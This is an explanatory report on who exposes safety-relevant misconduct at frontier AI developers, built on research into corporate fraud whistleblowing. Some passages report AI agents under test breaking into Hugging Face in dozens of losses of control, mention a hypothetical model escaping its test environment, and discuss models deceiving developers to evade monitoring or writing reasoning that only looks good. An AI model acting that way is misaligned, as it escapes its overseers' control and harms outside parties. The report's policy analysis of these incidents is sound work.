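# Who Exposes Misconduct Inside Frontier AI Companies

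## What counts as misconduct at an AI developer, and how it becomes known

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies know far more about their models than anyone outside, and in recent years employees, watchdog groups and state attorneys general have accused some of them of breaking rules or hiding facts about safety. Economists have long studied who exposes corporate fraud in other industries, but the record for AI developers is short, and much of it dates from 2026.

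Laws on frontier AI determine which developers they cover by the amount of computation used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union has a lower threshold of 10^25, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

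### Accidents, risks, disagreements and misconduct

Safety-relevant misconduct, or misconduct for short, means breaking a law, a binding rule or a public commitment, or concealing or misstating facts, in a way that bears on harm from an AI system. Tax fraud at an AI company would not count. Neither would much of what news reports about AI safety describe, because they often mix misconduct with accidents, risks that a company has openly declared, and staff disputes.

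In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview and acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. One was an accident in training, when a technical fault exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to the reward function, which scores the model during training. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and they have reason to keep it away from the reward function because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. The fault also affected two other models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post from an AI safety group, gives these details and points out that a smaller error of the same kind had already affected one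 of those models. Repeated carelessness is a fair ground for criticism, but it would be misconduct if Anthropic had broken a promise about how it trains its models or had kept the error quiet.

A company can also build something dangerous and say so publicly. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk when it released the model in September 2026. That rating, the top level of OpenAI's internal scale, means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI had disclosed the danger itself, so there was nothing hidden to expose, even though many people may think that nobody should sell such a model.

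Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe an argument inside both companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements. The employees may well be right, but the dispute is about what the companies should do next, and a company can make a reckless decision without breaking any rule.

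The Astra release also led to an accusation of misconduct in the strict sense. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's framework, dated May 2026, commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control over the model. The documents OpenAI published with its next three releases, including Astra, contain no such tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says this broke the law. OpenAI told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that it was "confident" in its compliance, and described its older Preparedness Framework, under which it does publish evaluations, as the foundation of its approach.

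Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a framework of this kind was little more than a public promise. A large developer in California now risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Kodama and Chen. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because each company writes much of what it can be fined for violating, a company that promises less has less to violate. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

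Events can also move from one category to another as facts come out. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", which sounds like an accident. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. He adds that OpenAI admitted to his office more than 80 losses of control during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the account of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company might reasonably publish only the serious cases, so whether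 the shorter list was concealment depends largely on what OpenAI let people believe about the rest. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI's response has been "extensive and transparent".

Neither of these accusations is a proven violation. Researchers who study corporate fraud face the same difficulty. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) worked mostly from lawsuits that companies had settled without admitting wrongdoing. They still called these cases frauds because they wanted to learn how bad conduct comes to light, not to establish intent. Anyone counting AI cases has to make a similar choice, and should still describe unproven misconduct as "alleged".

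### From act to exposure

Before the public learns of misconduct, someone has to notice it, have evidence of it and tell someone else. Then someone has to check the claim and publish it or act on it. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Misconduct can be hard to notice. The training error at Anthropic went undetected for a long time, and OpenAI says it learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, days after it happened. An employee may also see an act without knowing that it breaks a company promise. For example, an engineer who has never read the company's framework may mistake a skipped test for an ordinary schedule change.

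Evidence of misconduct is usually inside company systems, in training logs, test results and chat messages, and an employee who copies it may breach a contract and leave a record of having done so. The case collection of AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, includes a report that OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information.

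Employees often report misconduct inside the company first. Of the six named whistleblowers in the same collection, which covers large technology firms as well as AI developers, four raised their concerns internally before going outside. If managers fix the problem, the public may never hear of it. If they do nothing, the employee has to decide whether to go further, and contracts can make that harder. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork would have indefinitely barred departing staff from criticising the company, even based on public facts, with their equity at stake. LawAI, a legal research institute, says OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Some laws now protect certain reports to the authorities, but they may not cover reports to the press.

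Whoever receives the claim then has to find out whether it is true. A leaked memo can be genuine but mistaken, the company may decline to comment, and a second source may be too frightened to confirm. Collections of cases do not always settle the question. AIWI states that it did not contact the companies to corroborate its case studies, so its entries are only as reliable as the public reports behind them.

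Even a confirmed claim may not reach the public. An editor may find the story too technical or too risky to print. A regulator may have to keep it confidential. Under the AGORA text of SB 53, for example, California's public records law does not apply to developers' reports of critical safety incidents or to reports from protected employees. From 2027 the state will issue yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information about them. The attorney general can share the originals with other parts of government. Officials may therefore know of a violation that stays unknown to the public unless an agency brings a case in open court.

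### Who gets the credit

Several people usually help expose misconduct, so the answer to "who exposed it?" depends on which of them we count. Suppose an engineer discovers that her employer, an AI developer, skipped a safety test that its framework requires. She sends a reporter a memo about it. The reporter confirms the story with two of the engineer's colleagues and publishes it. Three weeks later a state regulator opens an inquiry, and a year after that it fines the company.

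A researcher who asks where the information came from will credit the engineer. She is the originating source, meaning the person or body that first held the information, whether or not the article names her. A researcher who asks who made the matter public will credit the reporter, who is the carrier, meaning the one who verified and published what the engineer supplied. A researcher who works from a database of official penalties will find a regulator's case, perhaps with no mention of the engineer or the newspaper. All three tallies would be accurate, but the first would support a policy of protecting staff, the second of paying for reporters, and the third of hiring investigators.

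The first revealer is the actor whose act starts the exposure of a hidden matter outside the company. In this story that is again the engineer, because her message to the reporter started the exposure. If she had sent the memo only to her manager, and the reporter had come across it a year later in the court file of an unrelated lawsuit, she would still be the originating source. But the reporter would have started the exposure, and so would be both first revealer and carrier.

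Dyck and colleagues made such decisions case by case, reading about 800 news articles for each. They looked for the actor who first brought a scandal to light, who was sometimes not the one the press had celebrated. For the collapse of the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. They did not credit Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the press labelled the Enron whistleblower, because they judged that events were already bringing the scandal to light when she disclosed what she knew. They credited a news outlet only if its article gave no specific source for the information, named or anonymous.

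Under that rule, a single line in the article can change who gets credit. If the reporter writes that "an employee" supplied the memo, the case counts as exposed by employees. If she leaves out the source to protect the engineer, it counts as exposed by the media, even though the engineer did the same thing. Dyck and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot rule out secret tips from employees, and that this biases their count against finding a role for employees. The bias could well be larger for AI developers, where sources have strong reasons to stay hidden.

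### Why AI developers are hard to observe

Much of the conduct that matters involves models that nobody outside the company can use. Sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Users can probe a public chatbot for faults, but they can't see how a company tests or uses an internal system. The law largely makes the same distinction between public and internal models. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others. A large developer must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these are also exempt from public records requests. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen reproduce, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach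 the market.

Secrecy has legitimate uses, which makes it harder to challenge. A developer's training methods are valuable to its rivals, and details of a security flaw can help attackers. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a valuable technique or an embarrassing test result. Subpoenas don't always produce the full record either. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

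A reporter who received the logs behind Anthropic's training error would need to know what a reward function is and why it should not have access to a chain of thought, and few newsrooms employ anyone who does. Even specialists need more than documents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, an evaluation team should have access, where security allows, to a model's internal signals, its reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, along with documentation, computing power and staff. The code also recommends at least twenty business days with the model before release. The developer controls most of these resources, so an evaluator who doubts the company's account often needs its cooperation to test it.

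Conduct can also be dangerous without being illegal. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The statute defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee watches a model escape its test environment and hurt nobody, her employer may have no duty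 to report it under the loss-of-control provision. Whether she has seen misconduct depends on what the company had promised and what it says afterwards.

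## Who exposed fraud at large companies

In the most careful count of who exposes corporate wrongdoing, which covers large American companies between 1996 and 2004, Dyck and colleagues found that no single group dominated. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, more than any other group, and five other groups each exposed at least 10%. The record for AI developers is too short for a similar count, so these shares are the natural starting point for an estimate.

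### The 216 alleged frauds

Dyck and colleagues took their list of frauds from securities class actions, in which shareholders jointly claim that a company misled them. They wanted a list that did not depend on what kind of person or organization exposed the fraud. US law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so a fraud that mattered to investors was unlikely to come out without a suit.

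However, many of these suits are weak. The economists began with 2,171 suits from 1996 to 2004 and kept the 501 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, including cases in which someone other than management had started the fraud. That left 230. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company had issued an optimistic forecast that it could not have known was wrong, leaving a final sample of 216.

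For each case, a law student and at least one of the economists read the news coverage and separately worked out who had started the exposure. A year later the economists recoded every case without looking at the first answers. They also posted the key articles online and asked other researchers for corrections. As a further check they looked at share prices, which fell by 20% on average in the two days around the date they had picked, so investors evidently learned something important at about that time.

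Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a strong incentive to spread bad news about a company, but they may face lawsuits if people know that it came from them. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked at how many of a company's shares traders had sold short in the three months before the fraud came out. If the figure was more than three standard deviations above its level in the year before, they credited the case to short sellers, even if someone else had seemed to be first. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. Of the 17 added cases, ten had previously been credited to the company itself, three to analysts, two to the media, and two to clients or competitors. The rule is debatable because heavy short selling shows that somebody expected bad news, but not that they helped to expose it.

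After this adjustment, the company's own management or board had exposed 64 of the 216 cases, or about 30%. Most of these disclosures came after a change of management or during a financial crisis. If a company confessed only because a whistleblower was about to speak, the economists credited the whistleblower. They left the 64 cases out of most of their analysis because they wanted to know who steps in when a company's own controls fail. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The equal-weighted share counts every case the same, and the value-weighted share weights each case by its fines and settlements.

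| First revealer | Cases | Equal-weighted share | Value-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
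| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Industry regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, oversee a company's products or operations and sometimes come across fraud while doing so. They exposed twice as many cases as the SEC, the agency that polices securities fraud.

Weighting cases by value makes little difference to most rows, but it nearly doubles the media's share, because the average media case carried about 1.8 times the weight of the average case overall. Dyck and colleagues explain that jump by arguing that reporters gain more from a scoop about a famous company than from one about an obscure company.

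A few very large cases could easily have dominated the last column. The median fraud in the sample cost $34 million in fines and settlements, while Enron cost $7.4 billion and the services company Cendant $9.7 billion, together about two-fifths of the total for all 216 cases. A newspaper exposed Enron and accounting staff exposed Cendant, so weighting cases by their full dollar cost would have given those two sources much of the credit. To prevent this, the economists capped the largest tenth of the cases at the same dollar amount. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2022) find in *Fraud Power Laws* that detected misstatements in general have a heavy tail, with extreme cases relatively common. Any value-weighted share therefore depends on a small number of very large frauds and on where the researcher sets the cap.

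### Why these actors and not others

Scholars had three established theories about who should expose fraud. The first, the legal view, is that auditors and the SEC should, because the law gives them that job. The second is that private lawyers should, because they earn a percentage of what they win. The third is that investors and the analysts and auditors who work for them should, because investors have money at risk.

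None of the three fits the table well. Auditors and the SEC together exposed 26 cases, no more than employees did, and law firms exposed five. Shareholders, analysts and auditors together exposed 42, or 28% of the cases, which is about the share expected by chance for three of the ten kinds of actor. Banks and bondholders exposed none.

Dyck and colleagues suggested that other things matter more. Some people can earn money from exposing a fraud without owning shares in the company, and others can advance their careers. Some learn about a fraud with little effort because they see the evidence in their ordinary work. An employee who maintains safety equipment may see records that a short seller would have to reconstruct from public accounts, if that were possible at all.

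To test these ideas, the economists listed, for each of the 152 cases, all ten kinds of actor that could have exposed the fraud, which gave 1,520 combinations, and marked the one that did. They then used a statistical model, a conditional logit, to estimate whether actors with a given characteristic exposed the fraud more often than the other candidates in the same case. Actors who stood to gain money were 23 percentage points more likely to expose the fraud, those who stood to gain in their careers were 11.5 points more likely, and those without direct access to inside information were 15 points less likely.

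When the economists weighted the cases by value, the effects of money and careers grew somewhat, to about 27 and 18 points, while the effect of access was no longer distinguishable from zero. Their explanation is that the cost of gathering information deters outsiders from exposing ordinary frauds but not very large ones, where they have enough to gain to justify the work. The media's large share in the value-weighted column fits this explanation.

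These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. The economists assigned each characteristic to whole groups. They applied "money" to short sellers and to health-care employees, who can often bring a qui tam suit, a lawsuit that pays a private person part of what the government recovers from a fraud against it. Those two groups exposed 29 cases, but the economists credited 17 of those to short sellers only because of the rule about unusual trading. It is somewhat reassuring that the results were similar when they used only the 112 cases in which they were most sure who revealed the fraud.

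"Career rewards" also grouped journalists, whose careers tended to benefit from breaking such a story, with auditors, who often lost the client. The model accounts for only a small part of the variation in who exposed a given fraud. It supports the general claim that incentives and access matter, but it doesn't show that the figure of 23 points holds in other industries.

### How firm is the ranking?

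With only 152 cases, chance strongly affects which group ranks first. If we treat the cases as a sample from a larger set of similar frauds, the 95% range for the employees' share is about 11 to 23%, and for the media's about 8 to 19%, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Employees exposed 26 cases and the media exposed 20. Tossing a fair coin 46 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. Even the gap between employees and auditors, who exposed 16 cases, could well be chance, but the gap between employees and the SEC is too wide for that. The study therefore gives good evidence that employees expose more fraud than the SEC, but very little evidence about the order of the six leading groups.

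The percentages also depended on the economists' own judgments. In a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19% of cases, industry regulators with 16%, and auditors and the media with 14% each. Employees ranked first in both versions, but regulators dropped from second place to a tie for fourth in the later one, and the auditors' share fell by about a quarter.

The economists' coding would have counted a fraud as a media case even if an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in the press. Their most reliable cases included a media case only if the article showed that the journalists had discovered the fraud themselves, and 13 of the 20 media cases met that test. The coding doesn't show where the other seven stories came from. As a rough estimate, if all seven began with an employee, the employees' share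 would rise from 17% to 22%, and the media's would fall from 13% to 9%. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the seven were surely a reporter's own work. But some of the 13 may also have begun with a tip, because a reporter who finds the decisive document in a public filing may have known where to look only because somebody told her.

Employees also supply information later in a case, which a count of first revealers misses. Shareholders' lawyers often support their complaints with confidential witnesses, most of them former employees, according to *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of shareholder litigation. The fraud is usually public by then, so including these witnesses would not change the table. But a case that the table credits to a law firm or the SEC may still depend heavily on information from insiders.

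Auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after July 2002, when Congress responded to the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors. They exposed 7 of the 114 frauds that ended before the Act (6%) and 9 of the 38 that ended afterwards (24%). Dyck and colleagues could not say which change was responsible, because several reforms arrived at about the same time and the collapse of Enron's auditor had frightened the whole profession. Still, the rise is one of the few shifts in their data too large to attribute to chance in a small sample. The share of frauds a group exposes seems to depend on the rules and pressures of the time as much as on any natural talent for finding fraud.

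*Who detects corporate fraud under the thriving of the new media?* (Sun, Sun and Wu, 2021) studied Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2015 and found that the media were the most important external force in exposing fraud. Analysts and short sellers, who together exposed more than a quarter of the American cases, rarely did so in China. The two studies cover different markets and somewhat different years, so comparing their exact percentages would mean little. But the ranking of who exposed the most fraud in the United States around 2000 clearly does not hold everywhere.

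### Fraud against the employer

People who want to show that whistleblowers matter often cite a much higher figure from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators that surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, and 43% of them came to light through a tip. Internal audit, the next most common method, found 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous.

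The 43% includes tips from everyone. Employees gave 55% of those tips, which account for about 24% of all cases. That is fairly close to the 17% in the study of large companies, though just outside that study's margin of error.

The two sources' results are close partly by accident, because they count different things. ACFE includes a case only if someone defrauded the organisation they worked for. About 90% of its cases involve the theft or misuse of the employer's assets, such as false invoices or stolen stock, and only 6% involve false financial statements. In the typical case, the company is the victim and its managers want to know about the fraud.

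In the class-action sample, by contrast, management had usually misled investors. A clerk who reports a colleague for stealing can expect her boss to be grateful, but if she reports her boss for inflating the company's revenue, the complaint may go to the people doing it or to others whose bonuses depend on it.

Misconduct at an AI developer can harm the company or benefit it. If an engineer sells the company's computing time on the side, the company would welcome a tip, and the case would fit well in ACFE's survey. If managers leave a bad test result out of a safety report, the omission benefits the company as long as nobody finds out. Most safety-relevant misconduct is of the second kind, and ACFE's figures are of little use for estimating how often employees expose it.

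ACFE also asks how the organisation found out about the fraud, not how the public did, and a tip can reveal fraud to a company without exposing it to anyone outside. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels most often told their direct supervisor first. After the discovery, management learned of the fraud in 64% of cases and the media in 1%. Of the organisations that never told the police, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

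The way ACFE collects its cases also affects its findings. It asks each investigator to describe the largest case they have recently completed, and only if the culprit is reasonably certain. Of the investigators who took part, 59% work in-house, where they are well placed to see tips that come through the company's own channels but are unlikely to be able to report frauds that their senior managers have hidden.

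### The frauds that nobody exposed

The shares so far cover only exposed frauds. Dyck and colleagues say they could not observe frauds that nobody caught, or those that a company stopped so early that the public never heard of them. The table therefore leaves out a board that quietly corrects a false account before publication, though the board may have done more good than a newspaper that exposes such a fraud three years later.

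The source used to compile a list of frauds also biases it. Companies that face shareholder lawsuits tend to be those whose share prices have fallen sharply (Dechow 2011), and lists of companies that corrected their accounts include honest mistakes. In *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014) used hand-collected data on 1,099 SEC enforcement cases to examine the biases in four popular databases. They write that investors learn of misconduct through a complex sequence of events, which is a reason for caution when a study credits a single actor with exposing a fraud.

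A list of misconduct by AI developers built from shareholder suits would leave out any company without publicly traded shares. It would also miss misconduct that does not affect the share price, which may well include broken safety promises.

Hidden fraud is harder to measure because nobody can count it directly. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* notes that the US government does not even measure the rate of corporate crime. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the detection likelihood, which is the probability that misconduct ever comes to light. The estimate required a group of companies in which almost every fraud had surfaced.

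The collapse of Arthur Andersen let economists study companies under unusually close scrutiny. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who did not want to inherit a hidden fraud, and reporters and short sellers searched for similar scandals. The economists compared these companies with the clients of other auditors. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001, which the sudden scrutiny could not have deterred, and that came out by the end of 2003.

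The calculation requires two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed fraud at the same rate as everyone else. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. Among former Andersen clients, the rate of exposed fraud then equals the true rate of fraud. Among other companies, it equals the true rate multiplied by the detection likelihood. Dividing one by the other cancels the true rate, which nobody can observe:

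detection likelihood = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The published results imply that about 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) corrected their published accounts, compared with about 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%). These figures exclude simple clerical errors. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so normal scrutiny would have exposed only about one in three companies that had misstated their accounts.

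The economists repeated the exercise with other measures. Securities frauds that auditors detected gave 0.29, securities class actions in general 0.47, and SEC enforcement releases 0.52. They trusted the corrections and the auditor-detected frauds most, because new auditors are well placed to find those. They combined the two to get their best estimate, 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. From this, they estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

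They regard 0.33 as an upper bound because the scrutiny may not have exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients. If it exposed only 80% of them, the true detection likelihood would be 80% of 0.33, or about 0.26. Scrutiny probably increased somewhat at other companies too, which would also make the normal detection rate look higher than it was.

The bound depends on the first assumption, that Andersen's clients had not cheated more than other companies. If they had, they would have had more frauds to expose, and the method would exaggerate how much stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in 1998 to 2000 on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting and found no evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the calculation for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and the two groups no longer differed by more than chance could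 explain.

One of the eight comparisons leaves some room for doubt. In the earlier period, 16.4% of Andersen's clients had accounts that later needed correcting, compared with 13.7% of other companies. The gap could easily be chance, but if it reflected a real difference in behaviour, the estimate from corrections would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40. Nervous new auditors may also have insisted on correcting borderline entries that other auditors would reasonably have accepted. Some of the counts are also small, since auditors detected only 21 frauds across both groups. A cautious reader might conclude only that the figure is well under half.

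Other researchers have reached even lower figures using different methods. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 22.3% of listed companies were misreporting in an average year, based on statistical models trained on regulators' past enforcement actions. It also estimates that about 7.2% of companies start misreporting each year and that regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of those.

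*How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* models how chief executives decide whether to break US accounting rules (GAAP), weighing the gains from false accounts against the risk of getting caught. It estimates the probability of detection over five years at about 14%. Audit Analytics' *The Misrepresentation of Earnings; by Dichev et al* summarises a study in which most of the chief financial officers interviewed believed that about one company in five intentionally misrepresents its earnings, though only 12 were interviewed.

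The 3.5% and 33% estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different events. The 3.5% figure is the chance of a regulatory penalty, and many frauds become public without one. It also covers any misreporting that regulators could have punished, much of which would never have led to a large shareholder settlement. None of these methods suggests that most corporate misreporting comes to light.

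If about a third of frauds ever surface, and employees were the first to reveal 26 of the 216 that did, then employees expose roughly 4% of all frauds at large companies, and the media about 3%. These estimates are crude because the detection likelihood and the shares come from different samples. They also don't show who could have exposed the rest. Outsiders may have had no way to notice most of the hidden cases. If so, the employees who knew about them and stayed silent matter far more than a 17% share suggests.

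Some direct evidence shows that people inside companies know of far more misconduct than the public does. Soltes (2018), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, obtained confidential records from several large multinational companies. On average, each company had confirmed more than two instances of financial misconduct a week. Public enforcement data would have suggested about one per company every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. The internal rate was about 450 times as high. Many of the internal cases may have been thefts and other offences against the company, of the kind common in ACFE's survey. Most would have been of little interest to a newspaper, but someone at the company had investigated and confirmed each one.

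## What makes employees report or stay silent

Dyck and colleagues argue that a company can hardly commit a large fraud without several employees knowing, and that most of those employees are not accomplices. Yet employees were the first to expose only 26 of the 216 frauds in their sample. Someone who knows of misconduct has to weigh what she would lose by reporting it against what she might gain, and in most jobs the losses are more certain and come sooner.

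### What reporting costs

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from the same study. In 82% of the cases with a named whistleblower (14 of only 17), the employee alleged that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different responsibilities. At least two of the 14 are poor examples of retaliation. One was a vice president of HealthSouth who himself received a 27-month sentence. Another was the new chief executive of ICG, who left soon after forcing the company to disclose its problems and was running another company within a year. If those two were not counted as retaliation, the figure would be 12 of 17, or 71%.

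Some individual stories are still bleak. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not find another job, had to leave his hometown, was threatened, and had his home broken into. He had also tried to make money from what he knew, betting against the company's shares until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. A short seller didn't pay him, a newspaper refused to, and the government would not hire him as a consultant. He got only a small consulting contract from a shareholders' lawyer.

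Many employees avoid these consequences by staying anonymous. The introduction to the economists' 2009 draft says that 45% did so, but the body of the paper says 37%. Its table lists ten unnamed sources in 27 cases, which supports the lower figure. At least two of the ten were unions or unionised workers acting together, so the share of individuals who stayed anonymous was lower still.

A much larger set of cases gives a similar rate of retaliation. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied qui tam suits, which reward people who expose fraud against the government. They read the court documents of 897 employees who had complained inside the company before suing. About 37% said that the company had fired them, 16% reported harassment and 10% reported threats. About a fifth reported no retaliation. These are still the whistleblowers' own accounts,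 given during a legal dispute, and employees who had suffered no retaliation might have been less inclined to sue.

The long-term damage looks smaller. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who had taken about 1.1 years on average to find new work. The next job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile, so the economists also ran background checks on a larger group. They compared these whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age in similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a gap of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year that was still there ten years later. They had no more divorces or other signs of social trouble than their former colleagues.

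The economists could not see anyone's salary, so they based the income figure on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same home would show no loss.

None of this proves that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet. Testing that requires something that changes the cost of losing a job without changing how much misconduct there is. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which reduce that cost. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, as expected if fear had been keeping employees quiet.

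Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed retail and food service workers and, as few researchers can, started from violations rather than complaints. They found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. Union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in complaints to the government. The disputes were mostly over pay, and a well-paid engineer can presumably find a new job more easily than a cashier, but she may also have more to lose. Research at Columbia Business School suggests that companies often give ordinary staff stock options to discourage them from publicly reporting accounting violations. That motive is hard to prove, because options also help to keep staff, but an employee who holds them does lose money if her disclosure lowers the share price.

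### What legal protection achieved after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was supposed to make it less risky for employees to report misconduct. It strengthened protection against dismissal for employees who report fraud, and it required the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting.

Dyck and colleagues compared frauds that ended before the Act with those that ended afterwards. The share exposed by employees fell from 18.4% (21 of 114 cases) to 13.2% (5 of 38), and they concluded that the new protection had not encouraged employees to come forward. They suggested that keeping a job does little for someone whose colleagues shun her, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

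The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Two more employee cases after the Act would have made the two shares identical. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so when the auditors' share jumped after 2002, the combined share of all the other groups had to fall. If we leave the auditors' cases out of both periods, the employees' share falls only from 19.6% to 17.2%. Weighted by value, the employees' share rose from 15.2% to 23.5%, but that increase depends on the same five cases and could come from one or two large ones.

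A bigger sample would not settle the matter either. The study leaves out frauds that companies stopped before they became public, so it would miss any that the new complaint channels caught early. It therefore gives no good evidence on whether Sarbanes-Oxley helped employees to speak.

### What a reward changes

An employee begins a qui tam suit by filing a complaint with a court, which keeps it sealed while the Department of Justice investigates. The department has 60 days at first but can ask for extensions, and most cases stay sealed for about two years. The department then decides whether to join the suit, which it does in about a quarter of cases. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money if the department joins and 25% to 30% if she continues alone.

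An employee who seeks a reward under this law for reporting to the government has a strong reason not to talk to reporters, because the court can dismiss her case if she discusses it publicly while it is sealed.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether rewards matter by comparing healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, with other industries. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). A gap that wide would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred samples, and it remained when they controlled for regulated industries and for companies with fewer layers of management.

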